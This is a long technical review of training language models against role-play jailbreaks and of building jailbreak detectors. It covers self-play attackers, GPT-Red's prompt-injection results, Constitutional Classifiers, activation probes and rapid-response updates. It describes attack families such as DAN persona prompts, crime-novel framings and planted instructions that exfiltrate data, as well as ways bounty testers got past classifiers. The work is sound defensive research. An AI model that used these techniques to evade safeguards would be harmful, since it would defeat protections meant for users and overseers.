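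Language models also choose their words partly at random, so the same attack can get a safe response on one attempt and an unsafe one on the next. For an attack the attacker never sends, the theorem then guarantees only that the average score is not negative. The theorem could allow a defender that scores 0.5 on nine responses out of ten and −1 on the tenth, because its average is 0.35.

*MAGIC* (Wen, He and colleagues, 2026) closes this gap with a stricter condition, the subgame perfect equilibrium, which requires the defender to give its best response to every possible attack, including those the attacker would never send. If a refusal always scores at least 0, the best response to any attack does too, so it cannot be unsafe. This argument assumes that the defender already responds optimally to every attack, and it does not depend on the attacker. In practice, training directly improves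 the defender only on the attacks it receives. Wen and colleagues say that finding the exact equilibrium is generally intractable for language models, so they approximate it by training one player at a time.

The theory gives a good reason to train both sides, but it isn't evidence that any particular model is safe. Stable training isn't enough evidence either. Wen and colleagues found that the attacker improved early on and then had increasing difficulty finding better attacks, which they describe as the game reaching an equilibrium. The same pattern would appear if the attacker had just stopped producing new kinds of attack.

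### Does an adapting attacker make the defender more robust?

Liu and colleagues report that self-play in Self-RedTeam produced attacks 17.8% more diverse in meaning than those from an attacker trained against a fixed defender. No tactic accounted for more than 30% of the self-play attacks. Self-RedTeam first appeared in 2025, and these figures are from the 2026 conference version.

The defender improved as well. On WildJailbreak, the test set from the WildTeaming project, attacks succeeded 74.2% of the time against the 14B version of Qwen 2.5 before training. Training on a fixed set of prompts reduced this to 50.5%, and self-play to 37.2%. The success rate of PAIR, which revises its attacks in response to the model's answers, fell from 21.8% to 10.8% after self-play. Liu and colleagues' headline figure is an improvement of up to 95%, but gains of that size were on plain harmful requests,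 where the success rate was already lower before training.

The results are less encouraging for personas. DAN, short for "Do Anything Now", is a collection of prompts from real users that tell the model to adopt a persona without rules. When training also included ordinary chat data, these prompts succeeded 10.6% of the time after self-play and 10.4% after training on fixed prompts, compared with 21.7% originally. Without the chat data, they succeeded 4.0% of the time after self-play and 12.2% after training on fixed prompts, but the self-play model's score for following ordinary instructions fell from 36.9 to 21.0. Some of the extra protection may have come from the model becoming worse at following instructions in general, including the instruction to play a character.

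The comparison with fixed prompts doesn't show that the attacker needs to keep adapting. The training set consisted of plain harmful and plain harmless requests, which were rewritten only in the runs with an active attacker. The defender trained on fixed prompts therefore seems to have seen no generated jailbreaks. Its weaker results show that training on rewritten requests helps, which WildTeaming had already found.

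Wen and colleagues made a fairer comparison. Their method, MAGIC, uses separate models for the attacker and the defender, and they tested a version in which they froze the attacker and trained only the defender. The table shows their results for Qwen 2.5 7B, with compliance rates converted to refusal rates.

| Training | Attack success, WildJailbreak | Refusals of harmless requests that look like jailbreaks | Refusals of harmless requests, XSTest |
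|---|---|---|---|
| None | 70.1% | 0.8% | 6.0% |
| Plain requests, no attacker | 12.7% | 50.4% | 0.4% |
| Frozen attacker | 12.7% | 8.4% | 18.8% |
| Adapting attacker | 19.8% | 3.2% | 5.5% |

Training against the adapting attacker left the defender slightly less robust on this test than training against the frozen one, but it improved how the model treated harmless requests. For people who want fiction, that improvement may matter more than a few points of attack success. However, the theory would suggest a gain in robustness, and these results come from one model and one test set of attacks. Whether adaptation itself makes defenders more robust is still an open question.

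The extra time needed for co-training does at least seem manageable. Liu and colleagues found that self-play took about 44% to 48% longer than training the defender alone, because the model had to write new attacks during training. When both methods also included chat data, they took almost the same time.

### One model or two?

Using one model for both roles saves memory, but the two roles may interfere with each other. The model is rewarded for getting around refusals as the attacker and for refusing as the defender, and both rewards adjust the same weights. Liu and colleagues reduce this problem by standardising the rewards for each role separately, which they found particularly important for good results.

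MAGIC avoids the conflict by using two models. An off-the-shelf model often refuses to write attacks, so Wen and colleagues first fine-tuned the attacker on examples of 20 rewriting strategies, including role-play and persuasion. These examples also gave its attacks some initial variety. During the game, the attacker learned to combine strategies, for example by adding translation to a persona. Wen and colleagues caution that what it explores depends heavily on the initial examples.

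MAGIC appears far stronger than Self-RedTeam in the paper's main results, where DAN prompts succeeded 4.3% of the time against MAGIC and 32.3% against Self-RedTeam. But MAGIC had an advantage in this test because the judge, Qwen3Guard, had also supplied its training rewards. The gap was much smaller on a different set of attacks judged by GPT-4o, where PAIR succeeded 25.3% of the time against MAGIC and 31.9% against Self-RedTeam.

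*Learning to Attack and Defend* (Bullwinkel, Kim and colleagues, 2026) also uses two models. Its method, AdvGRPO, builds up to co-training in stages. The attacker first learns to write single-message attacks against a fixed GPT-4.1. It can then move to longer conversations, where it reads each response before writing the next message and earns a reward for every turn. In co-training, the attacker and the defender alternate, each training for ten steps at a time.

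The early stages keep the defender from winning too easily. Deflecting weak attacks is easier than inventing strong ones, so an untrained attacker soon fails every time. That leaves little signal for GRPO training, the same problem that CHASE's defender had with most rewrites. When Bullwinkel and colleagues skipped the attacker's training, the attack success rate on WildJailbreak rose from 21.8% to 32.1%, but the second figure varied a lot between the three runs, with a standard deviation of 16.9 points.

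AdvGRPO also rewards the defender differently. Its judge rates each response from 0 to 10 on how well it matches the harmful aim (a), how harmful its content is (c) and how detailed it is (d). The attack score is

a × (c + d) / 200

and the defender's reward is 1 minus this score. Suppose a model writes a detailed scene but omits the dangerous part, and the judge gives it 1 for aim, 0 for harm and 8 for detail. The attack score is 8/200 = 0.04, so the defender earns 0.96, almost as much as it would for refusing. Self-RedTeam would give the same response 0 on a scale from −2 to 2. For fiction, AdvGRPO's reward looks like the better design.

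The table compares the methods using Bullwinkel and colleagues' figures, again with Qwen 2.5 7B as the defender. It includes AdvGame, an earlier method that trains two models on pairs of better and worse outputs. The figures in the first three rows come from the AdvGame paper.

| Defender | Attack success, WildJailbreak | Attack success, DAN | Refusals of harmless requests that look like jailbreaks | Refusals of harmless requests, XSTest |
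|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before co-training | 85.9% | 39.3% | 0.8% | 4.4% |
| Self-RedTeam | 41.1% | 36.6% | 1.6% | 17.2% |
| AdvGame | 8.5% | 10.3% | 5.6% | 18.8% |
| AdvGRPO, 7B attacker | 31.7% | 25.7% | 4.4% | 4.4% |
| AdvGRPO, 14B attacker | 21.2% | 24.0% | 11.2% | 6.4% |

AdvGame gave by far the best protection, but its defender refused almost a fifth of the harmless prompts in XSTest. AdvGRPO's defenders did much better on XSTest. The stronger attacker made the defender more robust, but also more likely to refuse harmless requests that resembled jailbreaks, which are the ones most like real requests for fiction. A likely reason is that the attacker didn't rewrite AdvGRPO's harmless training requests.

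Small differences between these methods don't mean much. For Self-RedTeam on this base model, Liu and colleagues report a 22.2% success rate for DAN prompts, Wen and colleagues report 32.3%, and the figure in the table above is 36.6%. The judges differed, and the trained models may have differed too.

### Why attacks lose their variety

Bullwinkel and colleagues found that their attacker used a narrower range of framings as training went on. By the end, it nearly always presented the request as part of a thriller or a crime novel. GRPO encourages this because it reinforces whichever framing already works and does not reward variety.

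They tried two remedies, both acting on the model's choice of individual words. One gives the attacker a bonus for being less predictable. This made its attacks somewhat more varied, with documentaries and training courses alongside the novels, but lowered the attack success rate from 83.9% to 73.4%. When they set the bonus a little higher, the attacker's output became incoherent. The other remedy rebalances the training updates so that the attacker doesn't become more predictable over time. This kept word choice stable, but the attacker kept using the novels.

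Crime-novel prompts with different wording still belong to one attack family, so Bullwinkel and colleagues suggest rewarding the attacker for using a strategy it hasn't tried recently, or training it against several different defenders. They also propose adding jailbreaks from outside sources to the defender's training, which wouldn't depend on the attacker improving.

These results are consistent with those of Liu and colleagues, who found that self-play kept attacks varied but that variety collapsed when the defender was fixed. Bullwinkel and colleagues ran their diversity experiment against GPT-4.1, which stayed fixed throughout. Training the defender too probably helps, since a framing stops earning rewards once the defender learns to refuse it. But it may not help enough. Bullwinkel and colleagues stopped co-training when the attacker's rewards levelled off, because they were concerned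 that the defender would otherwise overfit to the attacker's narrow strategies.

The lack of variety in the attacks probably hurt the defender. DAN prompts still succeeded about a quarter of the time against both AdvGRPO defenders, and Bullwinkel and colleagues suggest that this lack of variety may be why. If so, training against crime-novel prompts didn't protect the model well against persona prompts, even though both are forms of role-play.

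Co-training also helped only slightly against attacks that unfold over several messages, as role-play usually does. Wen and colleagues tested MAGIC against X-Teaming, an attack that plans a conversation and adapts as it goes. The share of harmful requests for which at least one of ten attempts worked fell from 94.9% before co-training to 85.4% after it. The success rate for individual attempts fell from 50.7% to 43.0%. Liu and colleagues found a similarly small drop on Qwen 2.5 7B, from 88% to 80%. The AdvGRPO defenders in the table trained only against attackers from the single-message stage, so their results don't show whether training on conversations would help.

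### GPT-Red

OpenAI's *GPT‑Red* (2026) describes co-training at the scale of a commercial model. The attacker, GPT-Red, trained by self-play against varied defender models that were learning at the same time. It earned rewards for causing a valid failure, and the defenders earned rewards for resisting the attack and completing their original task. OpenAI says the training used as much computing power as some of its largest training runs of this kind.

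GPT-Red mainly targets prompt injection. In a typical scenario, it controls part of a web page, a file or an email and tries to trick a model that reads it into sending private data elsewhere.

GPT-Red became a strong attacker. In scenarios it hadn't trained on, it found a successful attack against GPT-5.1 in 84% of cases, compared with 13% for human testers. After practising on a simulation, it also attacked a real vending machine run by an AI agent in the company's office. It lowered the price of an expensive item, got the agent to order a new item and offer it for 50 cents, and cancelled another customer's order.

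OpenAI trained GPT-Red alongside defender models that evolved with it, and then used the finished attacker to generate attacks for training GPT-5.6. The attacker and the released models also influence each other, but more slowly, as OpenAI has used earlier versions of GPT-Red in training each main model since GPT-5.3.

GPT-5.6 Sol, a version of the new model, fails on only 0.05% of GPT-Red's direct prompt injections, but GPT-Red's output helped train the model. The 0.05% is also a rate per attempt, whereas the 84% counts scenarios in which at least one attack worked. If each attempt had an independent 0.05% chance of success, an attacker with 1,000 attempts would have about a 39% chance of succeeding at least once. The company says only that a class of attacks discovered by an early version of GPT-Red now succeeds less than 10% of the time, down from over 95% on GPT-5.1.

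The company also says GPT-5.6's normal capabilities were unaffected and that it checked for unnecessary refusals, but it gives no scores for either. All of these figures come from the company. The announcement doesn't refer to a technical paper or give the number of defenders that took part, so it's hard for outsiders to judge which parts of the method mattered.

For role-play, GPT-Red is encouraging mainly as evidence that co-training works at a large scale. Training against many defenders is also one of the remedies Bullwinkel and colleagues proposed for attacks that become too similar. But prompt injection is easier to train against because the user has given the model a separate task. The right response is to ignore the planted instructions and finish that task, and a program can often check whether the model did. In a role-play jailbreak, the harmful request comes from the user, so the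 model has no other task to finish, and a judge has to decide whether a piece of fiction contains something dangerous. OpenAI reports no role-play results for GPT-Red, and we can infer very little about them from low failure rates on prompt injection.

OpenAI treats jailbreaks and prompt injection as separate problems in its own testing, and its August update on GPT-5.6 covers them under separate headings. In its safety documentation for the GPT-5.6 preview, OpenAI also reports using over 700,000 GPU-hours to search automatically for universal jailbreaks. Searching for weaknesses is different from training a model against the attacks the search finds.

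### Keeping the attacker private

A good attacker would be useful to a criminal for the same reasons it is useful to a developer. Its attacks also tend to work on models other than the one it was trained against. Bullwinkel and colleagues' strongest attacker has only 14 billion parameters, and they ran all their experiments on one machine with four GPUs. In multi-turn conversations, the attacker succeeded on 90% of harmful test requests against GPT-4.1 and on between 88% and 93% against three open models it had not been trained against.

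Removing a model's refusals doesn't by itself produce an attacker this strong. The best uncensored model that Bullwinkel and colleagues tested succeeded on 52.5% of the same requests against GPT-4.1, and most of the others did far worse. Most of the danger comes from the training, so a trained attacker needs more protection than an ordinary uncensored model.

OpenAI uses GPT-Red only internally, as a separate model from those it deploys. The deployed models are trained on GPT-Red's attacks but don't contain its weights. Self-RedTeam can't separate the two in the same way because its attacker and defender are one model. Anyone who gets the defender's weights also gets a model trained to write jailbreaks, and it would presumably still write them if given the attacker's instructions. If a developer plans to release a model openly, this is a stronger argument for using two models than any of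 the benchmark results.

Academic groups have been more open. Wen and colleagues published their code, and so did Liu and colleagues, who argue that finding weaknesses first is worth the risk of misuse. Bullwinkel and colleagues, however, removed parts of the successful attacks they printed and released no new datasets. Keeping GPT-Red private also has a drawback, because outside researchers can't use it to test or train their own defences.

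## How are jailbreak detectors trained on generated attacks?

Adversarial training changes the model that answers users, and several of the methods above made it less capable or more likely to refuse harmless requests. A detector is separate from that model, so developers can train it on attacks without changing how the model writes, and can retrain it when a new attack appears.

Role-play is also easier for a detector to handle than for the model itself. A model that is continuing a story has to follow the user's instructions, stay in character and decide whether to refuse, and these aims can conflict. A detector can ignore the plot and just check whether the text contains, for example, instructions for making a chemical weapon, which are as dangerous in a character's dialogue as anywhere else. Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025) give another reason for using detectors in *Constitutional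 Classifiers*. In early experiments, they fine-tuned a model on successful attacks, but the improvement didn't reliably carry over between settings, such as from ordinary text to code.

A detector can also work with a narrow definition of harm. The main detectors that Sharma and colleagues built looked only for information about chemical weapons. They are therefore unlikely to block someone writing a heist novel, but they offer no protection against other dangers. With this narrow definition, a model trained only to predict text made a better detector than one with safety training, probably because safety training had already given the model a broader idea of what counts as harmful.

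### From written rules to training examples

Constitutional Classifiers, which Anthropic published in January 2025, start from a list of rules called a constitution. Some rules describe restricted content, such as producing or acquiring certain chemicals. Others describe permitted content, including school chemistry, gardening advice and even harmful requests unrelated to chemical weapons. Because the rules are in plain language, a developer can cover a new danger by adding a rule and generating more data.

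The data comes from these steps:

1. A language model that developers have trained to be helpful, but not to refuse, writes requests that fall under each rule.
2. The same model writes harmful and harmless answers to them, and another model removes any accidental refusals.
3. The researchers transform the examples. They translate or paraphrase them, change the standing instructions that come before the conversation, or apply known jailbreak techniques, sometimes several at once.
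4. In some versions, a model also reads descriptions of known kinds of jailbreak and writes new attacks. It outlines a whole conversation before filling in the messages, which lets it produce long attacks and attacks spread over several turns.

Transforming an example is much simpler than inventing an attack. A request for restricted information is still one after translation, so it usually keeps its label. An attack that a model invents can drift from the original question, as happened with the generators in the previous sections, so someone has to check it.

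### Checking the prompt and the answer

The first version used two fine-tuned language models as classifiers. The input classifier reads the user's prompt inside a template that describes the task, and predicts a verdict as the next piece of text. Sharma and colleagues also trained it to block prompts that try to make the answer unreadable to the output classifier.

The output classifier gives the answer a new score after every token (a word or piece of a word), so the system can stop an answer partway through. Its loss is

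L = λ × L_text + the sum over t of BCE(y, p_t)

Here y is 1 if the complete answer is harmful and 0 if not, and p_t is the classifier's estimate, after t tokens, of the probability that the complete answer will be harmful. BCE is binary cross-entropy, which equals −log(p_t) for a harmful answer and −log(1 − p_t) for a harmless one. L_text is the ordinary loss for predicting text, weighted by λ and included to stop the classifier from forgetting what it learned about language.

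This loss treats every token alike, but a streaming system can't undo a decision to stop. If the classifier gives four successive tokens of a harmless answer the scores 0.1, 0.8, 0.1 and 0.1, the second score would end the answer, yet the loss is only about 1.9 because the other three scores are low. Sharma and colleagues therefore also used the highest score so far in place of the current one. The scores become 0.1, 0.8, 0.8 and 0.8, and the loss rises to about 4.9, so training penalises the false alarm much more heavily.

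Using the highest score from the start can make training unstable, because each update then corrects only the highest-scoring token. The researchers began with the ordinary scores and moved gradually to the running maximum over the first three-quarters of training.

A streaming classifier could also catch a harmful answer too late. To check this, Sharma and colleagues cut off each blocked answer at the token where the classifier would have stopped it. Out of about 10,000 attacks, 117 (1.17%) had produced harmful information by then.

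### How well the first version worked

The main test used synthetic attacks on ten questions about chemical weapons. The researchers combined jailbreak techniques from published work, their own testing and text transformations, and discarded attacks that failed even against a model without safety training. They also set aside 5,681 attacks made with techniques and transformations absent from the training data.

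Claude 3.5 Sonnet alone refused 14% of held-out attacks, which the classifiers hadn't trained on. Adding the classifiers raised the refusal rate to over 95%, though none of these attacks changed in response to being blocked. The output classifier did better on the held-out attacks than on the familiar ones. Sharma and colleagues suggest that this is partly because the held-out techniques were new only to the input classifier, and partly because they made the model write worse answers, which looked more suspicious.

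The classifiers raised the refusal rate on a sample of 5,000 real conversations by 0.38 percentage points, or about 19 conversations, and required 23.7% more computation. Users who ask about chemistry would notice the false refusals more, because the classifiers blocked 3.4% of real users' chemistry prompts on top of the 3.6% that the model refused by itself.

Sharma and colleagues also invited people to attack an earlier prototype, which guarded against a wider range of weapons information. They offered up to $15,000 for a universal jailbreak. About 183 people actively took part and spent an estimated 4,720 hours in total (90% confidence interval 3,242 to 7,417). They tried many approaches, including role-play and persona prompts. None of their 113 reports got answers to all ten target questions with at least half the detail that an unrestricted model would give. The most successful reports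 mostly exploited weaknesses in the automatic grading.

However, the prototype refused about 44% of ordinary traffic, which made it unusable in a real product and should also have made it hard to get past. The researchers later built a version for the same subject that refused about 1.74% of traffic and blocked an even larger share of a sample of the recorded attacks. But the participants had designed those attacks for the prototype, and might have found others against the new version.

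One report at first seemed to contain a universal jailbreak, but it relied on a bug that let users receive up to 128 more tokens after the output classifier had flagged an answer. Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers*, a later summary for general readers, says that participants in a bounty programme found one universal jailbreak against the first-generation classifiers. It isn't clear whether this refers to the same report or a later discovery.

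Nearly all of the protection against the recorded attacks came from the classifiers rather than from ordinary safety training. On a random tenth of the prompts from the bounty programme, attacks succeeded about 16% of the time against a model with no safety training, 14% against the normal, safety-trained model, 2% with an input classifier added and 0.5% with both classifiers. The success rate was low even without safety training, probably because participants had changed their questions so much to get past the classifiers.

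### How much did the generated attacks contribute?

Sharma and colleagues left the attacks that a model wrote from descriptions out of the system that produced the 95% result, because the harmless examples that came with them were too similar to the restricted categories and made the training data noisy. They did use such attacks in the bounty prototype and say that these improved its performance, but they don't give a figure. When they used this data, the attacks and the matching harmless conversations generally made up less than 2% of the training examples.

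The attack-writing model often produced conversations that got a harmful answer, but not to the original question. Training on all of these led the detectors to flag harmless prompts. The researchers fixed this by comparing each answer with an unrestricted model's answer to the original question, asked directly. They kept the attack only if the two answers contained much of the same information. This test is stricter than asking a judge whether an answer seems harmful, because the judge has a specific answer to compare it with.

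The evidence for transformed examples is better. Sharma and colleagues trained classifiers with different numbers of transformations and found that using more generally raised the share of attacks caught at a fixed rate of false alarms. Larger classifiers and more training data also helped. So generated variants seem to make a detector more robust, even when they come from techniques people chose rather than from a program that searches for new jailbreaks.

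In another test, the researchers removed all the examples generated from the permitted categories and kept only a general pool of harmless text. Including the generated harmless examples improved robustness by over 40%. Harmless examples help to catch attacks because a developer has to set the detector's threshold high enough that it rarely blocks ordinary users. If the detector gives high scores to school chemistry, the threshold has to go up, and more real attacks fall below it. Harmless stories would probably serve the same purpose for a detector meant to handle fiction.

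In 2026, Anthropic still listed automated attack generation as a future way to improve its classifiers' training data. Its detectors are therefore good evidence that training on synthetic examples works, but weak evidence that training on the output of an adaptive jailbreak generator does.

### Judging the answer together with the prompt

Separate classifiers for prompts and answers each miss part of the context. The purpose of a prompt may not be clear until the model starts to respond, and an answer may look harmless without the user's earlier messages. This is a particular problem for fiction, where the meaning of a line often depends on the text before it.

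Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, found two classes of attack that exploited these gaps in Anthropic's first system. The attacks they measured also lowered Claude Opus 4's accuracy on a set of graduate-level science questions, from 74.2% to 49% under one attack and to 32.3% under another. The size of the difference between the two attacks worried the researchers, since it suggests that attackers could find versions that reduce accuracy less.

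Their solution was an exchange classifier, which reads the prompt and then uses it as context to keep checking the answer as the model writes it. The researchers found that their ordinary input classifier already worked well when they also gave it the answer, so they used it without special training. However, a larger model now had to read every answer, which raised the safeguards' computing costs by about 50%.

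Cunningham and colleagues tested this and two later systems by offering bounties for universal jailbreaks. They counted a vulnerability as high-risk if one attack got answers to more than five of eight target questions, each with at least half the detail that an unguarded model would give. The table shows the results and the computation each system uses relative to the version with separate classifiers.

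| System | High-risk vulnerabilities | Testers' queries | Relative computing cost | Real traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate input and output classifiers | 13 | 695,000 | 100 | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | 2 | 226,000 | 150 | 0.038% |
| Two-stage cascade | 5 | 569,000 | 27.8 | 0.036% |
| Cascade with probe | 1 | 198,000 | 3.5 | 0.050% |

The exchange classifier had less than half as many vulnerabilities per query as the separate classifiers, but the counts are very small. If the two systems were equally robust and every query was equally likely to reveal a vulnerability, two or fewer of the 15 vulnerabilities would be found in the exchange classifier about a quarter of the time by chance. The systems also guarded different models, though Cunningham and colleagues doubt that this mattered much. Seeing both sides of an exchange plausibly helps, but these numbers alone aren't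 enough to establish that.

### Sending only suspicious exchanges to a larger classifier

Most conversations are obviously harmless, so running a large classifier on all of them would waste compute. In the cascade, a small classifier screens every exchange and passes suspicious ones to a larger classifier, which decides whether to block them. Many false alarms from the small classifier are acceptable because its flags only trigger a second check.

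The small classifier uses about a third as much compute as the large one, and it passed on roughly 10% of traffic to the large one. The cascade therefore uses about 0.33 + 0.10 = 0.43 times as much compute as running the large classifier on everything. Together with newer models and more efficient software, the cascade cut compute to less than a fifth of what the exchange classifier uses.

In the bounty programme, testers found vulnerabilities in the cascade at almost the same rate as in the exchange classifier. None of their attacks got the guarded model to answer all eight questions in as much detail as an unguarded model. But Cunningham and colleagues add in a footnote that experts outside the programme found universal jailbreaks for the cascade, with substantial effort and automated tools. This is a good reason to be cautious about the other bounty results, since a few hundred thousand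 queries from paid volunteers may be weak evidence of what a skilled team with its own attack software could do.

### Reading the model's internal activations

The final system replaces the small classifier with a linear probe, a very simple classifier that reads the guarded model's activations. The model already computes these numbers to write its answer, so using them adds almost no computation. At each token, the probe multiplies the activations by learned weights, adds the results and converts the total into a probability of harm. For one open model, Cunningham and colleagues estimate that a probe takes about 377,000 operations per token, compared with about 8 billion for even a small separate language model.

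Training a probe raises a problem that matters for stories. The label applies to a whole exchange, but a harmful exchange may begin in exactly the same way as a harmless one. If training counts every token equally, the probe learns to be suspicious of openings that contain nothing wrong. Cunningham and colleagues dealt with this by averaging the scores over 16 tokens, which smooths out isolated spikes, and then giving more weight to the tokens with the highest averaged scores:

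w_t = exp(z_t / τ) / the sum over all tokens of exp(z / τ)

Here z_t is the averaged score at token t, before its conversion to a probability, and τ, which the researchers set to 1, controls how strongly the weighting favours high scores. In an exchange with just four scores, −2, −2, −2 and 3, the last one gets 98% of the weight. If the exchange is harmful, the loss is only about 0.09, compared with 1.6 if all the tokens counted equally, so the probe is barely penalised for treating the harmless opening as harmless. If the exchange is harmless, the high score at the end produces a loss of about 3.0 instead of 0.9, which strongly discourages false alarms.

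The best probe missed about 1.4% of attacks when tested on about 7,000 exchanges from human testers whose work was not in the training data. This was better than the small classifier from the cascade and almost as good as the large one, but the probe flagged harmless scientific requests more often. Combining the probe with a separate classifier worked better than combining two separate classifiers, because the probe and a classifier shared fewer mistakes than two classifiers did.

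Probes may be especially useful against role-play, because they could detect the harmfulness signal that often remains when a jailbreak suppresses the refusal signal. Anthropic argues that a model's internal activations are much harder for attackers to manipulate than its final output. That is plausible, but persuasion can sometimes flip the harmfulness signal too, so a probe shouldn't be the only safeguard. Developers also have to train a new probe for each new model, because a probe depends on one model's activations.

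In the production system, the probe passed about 5.5% of exchanges to a larger classifier. The final score gave the probe's score a weight of 0.55 and the classifier's a weight of 0.45. During a month-long trial on Claude Sonnet 4.5 traffic, the system flagged 0.05% of queries. According to Anthropic, the system adds roughly 1% more computation when it guards Claude Opus 4.

Human testers spent an estimated 1,736 hours attacking this system and found one high-risk vulnerability and no universal jailbreak. Cunningham and colleagues call it their most robust system. But if it had the same rate of vulnerabilities as the cascade, 198,000 queries would be expected to reveal only 1.7, and testers would find one or none almost half the time. The drop in cost is much clearer than any gain in robustness over the cascade, which experts had broken. In May 2026, *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their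 Capabilities* reported that one existing method got at least 92% of its queries past Anthropic's latest deployed classifier on each of three Claude models.

### Attacks spread over a conversation

A role-play jailbreak may develop over many messages, none of which looks dangerous alone. A detector could process the whole conversation as one long text, but the amount of computation grows quickly with length because a transformer, the usual kind of language model, compares every token with every other. A conversation of 24 messages with 256 tokens each has 6,144 tokens and requires about 37.7 million comparisons in each layer. Processing the messages separately requires only about 1.6 million, but the detector then misses how the messages relate.

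*Scalable Hierarchical Attention Transformers for Multi-Turn Jailbreak Detection in Long Conversations* (Hu, Salih and colleagues, 2026) describes a compromise developed at the security company Zscaler. One part of the detector reads each message separately and summarises it as a list of numbers. Another part compares the summaries in sequence to detect patterns such as gradual escalation. It can also check individual words in any message when the summaries leave out something important.

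The detector's training set contained 98,626 conversations, about half of them jailbreaks. Roughly half of the jailbreaks used a persona, an academic pretext, or a fictional or hypothetical scenario. The harmless conversations included real chats and "hard negatives", which resembled attacks in length or structure but had no harmful aim.

On 14,038 test conversations, the detector caught 92.1% of jailbreaks and wrongly flagged 2.8% of harmless conversations. Claude Opus 4.7, acting as a detector without this training, caught 78.3% and wrongly flagged 5.8%. A simpler detector is a better comparison because it used the same component to read messages but averaged the summaries. It caught 75.6% and wrongly flagged 4.6%, so the way a detector combines messages makes a large difference. Averaging lets many ordinary messages outweigh a few suspicious ones.

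These results probably overstate how well the detector would do against unfamiliar attacks. Hu and colleagues removed test conversations that shared an opening or an ending with the training data, but most of the attack strategies and several of the sources of harmless chat appear in both sets. They left adaptive attackers to future work. The detector reads only the first 256 tokens (somewhat under 200 words) of each message, and only the 24 most recent messages, so it would miss much of a long collaborative story. Its false alarm rate of 2.8% is far higher than the 0.05% of traffic that Anthropic's system flagged, although the two figures come from very different conversations.

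*Peak + Accumulation* (2026) describes several other detectors for whole conversations. One compresses the conversation into a single message before classifying it. This reduced the text to process by 94.6%, and the detector still caught 93.8% of attacks. The paper also cites evidence that attacks over several turns work about as well as repeated single-turn attempts. If that is generally true, a detector should look for repeated attempts more than for a gradual change of subject.

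Two recent studies have conflicting results on whether more context helps detectors. Qiu and Li (2026), in *Jailbreak Detection on Large Language Models via Contrastive Prototype Structures*, trained a model to place harmful and harmless texts in different regions of a numerical space. Their detector labels a new text by whether it lies closer to typical harmful examples or typical harmless ones. It classified more conversations correctly when it read all the user's messages so far than when it read only the current one. The attacks in this test relied on word substitution, so the result may not apply to attacks that use stories.

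Sheta, Deuja and colleagues (2026), in *Does the Unsafe Gradient Survive a Conversation?*, found the opposite with a detector that measures how a prompt would push the model's weights if the model were trained to comply with it. Harmful prompts tend to push the weights in a similar direction. On real conversations, the detector worked best when it scored each user message separately, and got worse as it processed more of the conversation at once. A likely reason for the disagreement is that Qiu and Li adapted their detector to data from the same collection of attacks, whereas Sheta and colleagues applied a method designed for single prompts to longer text, where the harmless messages diluted the signal.

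Sheta and colleagues also showed that testing on generated harmless conversations can make a detector look better than it is. They measured the probability that the detector gives a randomly chosen attack a higher score than a randomly chosen harmless conversation, where 0.5 is no better than guessing. The probability was 0.98 with 183 harmless conversations written by a language model, on subjects such as cooking and travel, but 0.76 with 2,000 real ones. A threshold that worked well on the generated conversations wrongly flagged more than 90% of the real ones.

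The detector did even worse against 149 successful attacks in which a program escalated its requests gradually. When it scored each message separately, its result was 0.50, and when it read longer stretches, it ranked the attacks as less suspicious than ordinary chat. The detector saw only the user's messages, which in these attacks stayed close to normal conversation until the model produced the harmful answer. A detector that also reads the model's answers, as Anthropic's exchange classifier does, would have a chance to catch the attack at that point.

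## How are guardrails updated after deployment?

No training set can cover every story, persona or pretext that a user might invent. Anthropic trained its detectors on a wide range of synthetic attacks, but outside experts still found universal jailbreaks for one version. A developer can expect more jailbreaks and aim to notice each new one quickly and block everything similar to it. This resembles patching software, but the developer has to teach the guardrail to recognise the new attack, usually from a handful of examples, because there is no single faulty line of code to correct.

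An update typically involves these steps:

1. **Detect.** A monitoring system, a user or an outside tester finds a conversation in which the model gave a harmful answer.
2. **Confirm.** Staff or a judge model check that the answer is harmful and that the approach works again on other requests.
3. **Generate variants.** A language model writes many more attacks in the same style.
4. **Retrain.** The developer trains the guardrail on the variants, together with harmless examples.
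5. **Check harmless traffic.** The developer measures how many more ordinary conversations the new guardrail would block.
6. **Release.** The new guardrail replaces the old one, and monitoring continues.

The generator's task is easier here than in co-training, because it only has to imitate an attack that somebody has already found.

### Turning one example into a thousand

Peng, Michael and colleagues (2024), in *Rapid Response*, ran the first clear test of this approach. They noted that attackers had publicly broken some of the strongest defences within hours of release, and that a decade of research on similar attacks against image-recognition systems had made little progress. So they measured how well a guardrail could adapt after a few successful attacks, rather than how well it resisted attacks from the start.

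Peng and colleagues used six attack methods. One rewrote a request repeatedly until the model complied, one moved a conversation gradually towards a forbidden subject, and one placed the request inside another task. The others used ciphers, fabricated examples of a compliant assistant, or instructions to relax the rules. For each method, the defender saw between one and a few successful attacks. Llama 3.1 70B then summarised the strategy behind each example and tried 1,000 times per method to write attacks in the same style for different harmful requests. The researchers call this jailbreak proliferation.

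Of the five ways compared for using the generated jailbreak variants, fine-tuning a classifier that reads the user's prompt worked best. After training based on one example of each attack method, the classifier reduced the attack success rate by 99.6% on new attacks made the same way and by 93.6% on attacks made with altered versions of the methods, averaged over three target models. Text-matching rules written by a language model also did well against the original methods but lost much more of their effect against the altered versions, presumably because an attacker can easily change the wording that a rule matches.

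Most of the improvement came from the variants. When the researchers fine-tuned the classifier on repeated copies of the observed attacks alone, the average attack success rate across both kinds of test was 12%. With the full set of variants, it was about 1.3%. A better generator also helped, though less consistently. Replacing the weakest generator with the strongest reduced the success rate by roughly 40%.

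However, the altered versions belonged to the same attack families as the originals. They typically added misspellings, switched to another cipher or used more fabricated examples, so the 93.6% doesn't show that the classifier would stop a new family. None of the six methods relies mainly on a persona or a story, although the one that rewrites requests can use both.

The effect on harmless users looked small. Peng and colleagues adjusted the classifier's threshold to keep its refusal rate the same as before, and refusals of real ChatGPT users' queries rose only slightly. But the classifier had trained on harmless queries from the same collection, and they acknowledge it may simply have become better suited to that collection. The collection also excludes text that moderation tools flagged as inappropriate, so it probably contains little dark fiction.

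The experiment also assumed that developers can tell afterwards which answers were harmful. The defender received confirmed successful attacks and didn't have to find them. The results are therefore good evidence that a guardrail can learn quickly from an example, but they don't show how quickly a developer would find one.

### A test on attacks by people

Anthropic later tested proliferation on human attacks and described the results in a report on its ASL-3 safeguards, which are protections for models that might help someone build a chemical, biological or nuclear weapon. It divided about 16,000 prompts from people who had attacked its early classifiers into an earlier half and a later half. Training on variants of the earlier half reduced the success rate of attacks in the later half from 11% to 0.53%.

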